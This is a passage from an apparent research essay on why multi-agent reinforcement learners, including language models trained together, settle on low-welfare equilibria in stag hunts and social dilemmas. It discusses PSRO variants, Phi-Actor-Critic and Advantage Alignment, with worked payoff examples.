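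A direct test would train the same agents once on their own rewards and once on the team's total. Atif and Atif included this control, but in a task without a penalty for lone captures. In a task with that penalty, switching from team to individual rewards would also change the incentives. A hunter that receives only its own penalties loses nothing when its partner attempts a capture alone, so holding back becomes more attractive. The experimenter would have to account for this before concluding whether noise is the cause.

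### Steering towards equilibria with higher total reward

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are a different way of training agents, and they can fail for the same reason even though no two agents learn at once. PSRO keeps a list of policies for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Simulate the listed policies against each other to estimate a payoff table.
2. Find an equilibrium of that table.
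3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against the equilibrium, and add it to the list.

Suppose PSRO starts the running stag hunt example with only a uniformly random policy on each player's list. The best reply to that policy is B, which earns 2.5 on average, while A earns 2. In the new payoff table, B does better than the random policy against either policy, so both players choose B. The best reply to B is again B, so the process stops at (B,B) without adding A. Each new policy trains against a fixed partner, so this failure doesn't require a moving target or feedback between learners.

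*Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Gu and Wellman, 2025) introduces Ex²PSRO, which changes the training step. The method first creates an exploration policy that imitates behaviour with a high total reward. It then trains the new policy to do well against the current equilibrium while staying close to the exploration policy.

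In the stag hunt, two random policies play (A,A) in a quarter of rounds, and those rounds have the highest total reward, 8. An exploration policy that imitates those rounds would favour A, and a strong enough pull towards that policy would add A to the list. The method that solves the table would still have to choose (A,A) over (B,B).

Nguyen and colleagues found that Ex²PSRO tended to reach equilibria with higher total reward than ordinary PSRO in a bargaining game and a social dilemma, without extra simulation. This supports the idea that exploring poorly chosen behaviours can prevent agents from reaching better equilibria. But one player can be worse off even when the total reward is higher, so the result does not establish that the equilibria ordinary PSRO found were Pareto-dominated.

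*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) maximises the sum of the agents' expected returns while limiting each agent's regret, which is roughly how much that agent could gain by deviating. Neither equilibrium of the stag hunt leaves any regret, so the limit doesn't distinguish them, but total reward is 8 at (A,A) and only 4 at (B,B). At a uniform start, the slope of total reward with respect to agent 1's probability of playing A is 6 × 0.5 − 1 = 2, while the slope of agent 1's own reward is −0.5. Limiting each agent's regret separately also discourages solutions in which one agent makes most of the sacrifice.

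A team can also learn a bad division of labour without being at a Pareto-dominated equilibrium. Qu and colleagues report that independent PPO repeatedly learned equilibria in which one agent does the work and the other benefits from it. In one of their games, both agents receive the full reward if at least one contributes, but contributing lowers an agent's own payoff. The agent that contributes nothing already gets the highest possible payoff, so no other outcome is better for both. Such results are evidence of free-riding rather than of the failure in the stag hunt.

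### Language models trained together

Pretrained language models do not start from uniform policies, so experiments with them can test whether random early play is necessary for bad outcomes. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of models on three repeated social dilemmas. They used a standard policy-gradient method in which each agent maximises its own reward.

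In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the roles change between rounds. If both claim everything, each gets five coins, and the average reward is (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5. If the player who values the coins more always gets all ten, the average is 50. In the second game, the players divide several kinds of items without exchanging messages. The third game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

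| Game | Both greedy | After training with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 1.0 | 2.96 |
| Splitting items without messages | 82.5 | 109.8 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 |

Ordinary training led every model family to the greedy payoffs in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the greedy payoff and became less cooperative as they trained. Advantage Alignment, which takes the partner's learning into account, usually reached a better outcome, although two of eight seeds still ended in greedy play.

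Random partners cannot be the main cause of this decline. In a single round of Trust-and-Split, claiming more coins never reduces an agent's own share, whatever its partner claims. Similarly, an agent always gets a higher reward by defecting in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents therefore have an incentive to become greedy even if they start out cooperative.

Cooperation can be the better choice over many rounds if the partner reciprocates. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs and ten rounds, two players that cooperate first and then copy each other's last move earn 30 each. When a player that always defects meets a copying player, the defector earns 14 and the copying player earns 9. Two constant defectors earn 10 each. The choice between these two strategies is a stag hunt, and copying has the higher expected payoff even if the probability that the partner copies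 is only 6%. But constant defection earns more against a partner that always cooperates or acts at random, because that partner does not respond to what the player does.

Further experiments by Piche and colleagues fit this account. A model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it in Trust-and-Split, while a model trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, which punishes greedy proposals, learned to cooperate.

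One of their ablations also helps to separate the effects of noisy credit from those of bad incentives. Without a baseline that reduces noise in the returns, Trust-and-Split agents averaged 27.0, and the noise stalled learning near the original model's behaviour. With the baseline but without the term that accounts for the partner's learning, they averaged a similar 29.0, but ordinary incentives taught them to be greedy.

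The games had a fixed length, which complicates the comparison between equilibria. If players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and by the same reasoning, they have no reason to cooperate in any earlier round. Cooperation is then not an equilibrium, although it still gives both players more. Piche and colleagues report that training with random game lengths made no observable difference in games meant to continue indefinitely with discounted rewards.

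To test the original explanation more closely, researchers could train language models together on a stag hunt and vary their starting policies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives models the exact payoffs of the running game and a riskier version in which the stag is worth hunting only if the partner hunts it more than 75% of the time. Measuring how often each model chooses the stag before training would show which side of the threshold a pair starts on.

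The instructions would have to stay the same, however. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), each model in a four-player stag hunt receives a prompt to analyse "the risk of coordination failure" before it chooses. Such wording could make a model more cautious before any training begins. If pairs that started above the threshold learned to hunt the stag and those that started below it learned to hunt the hare, the result would support the explanation without relying on random initial policies.
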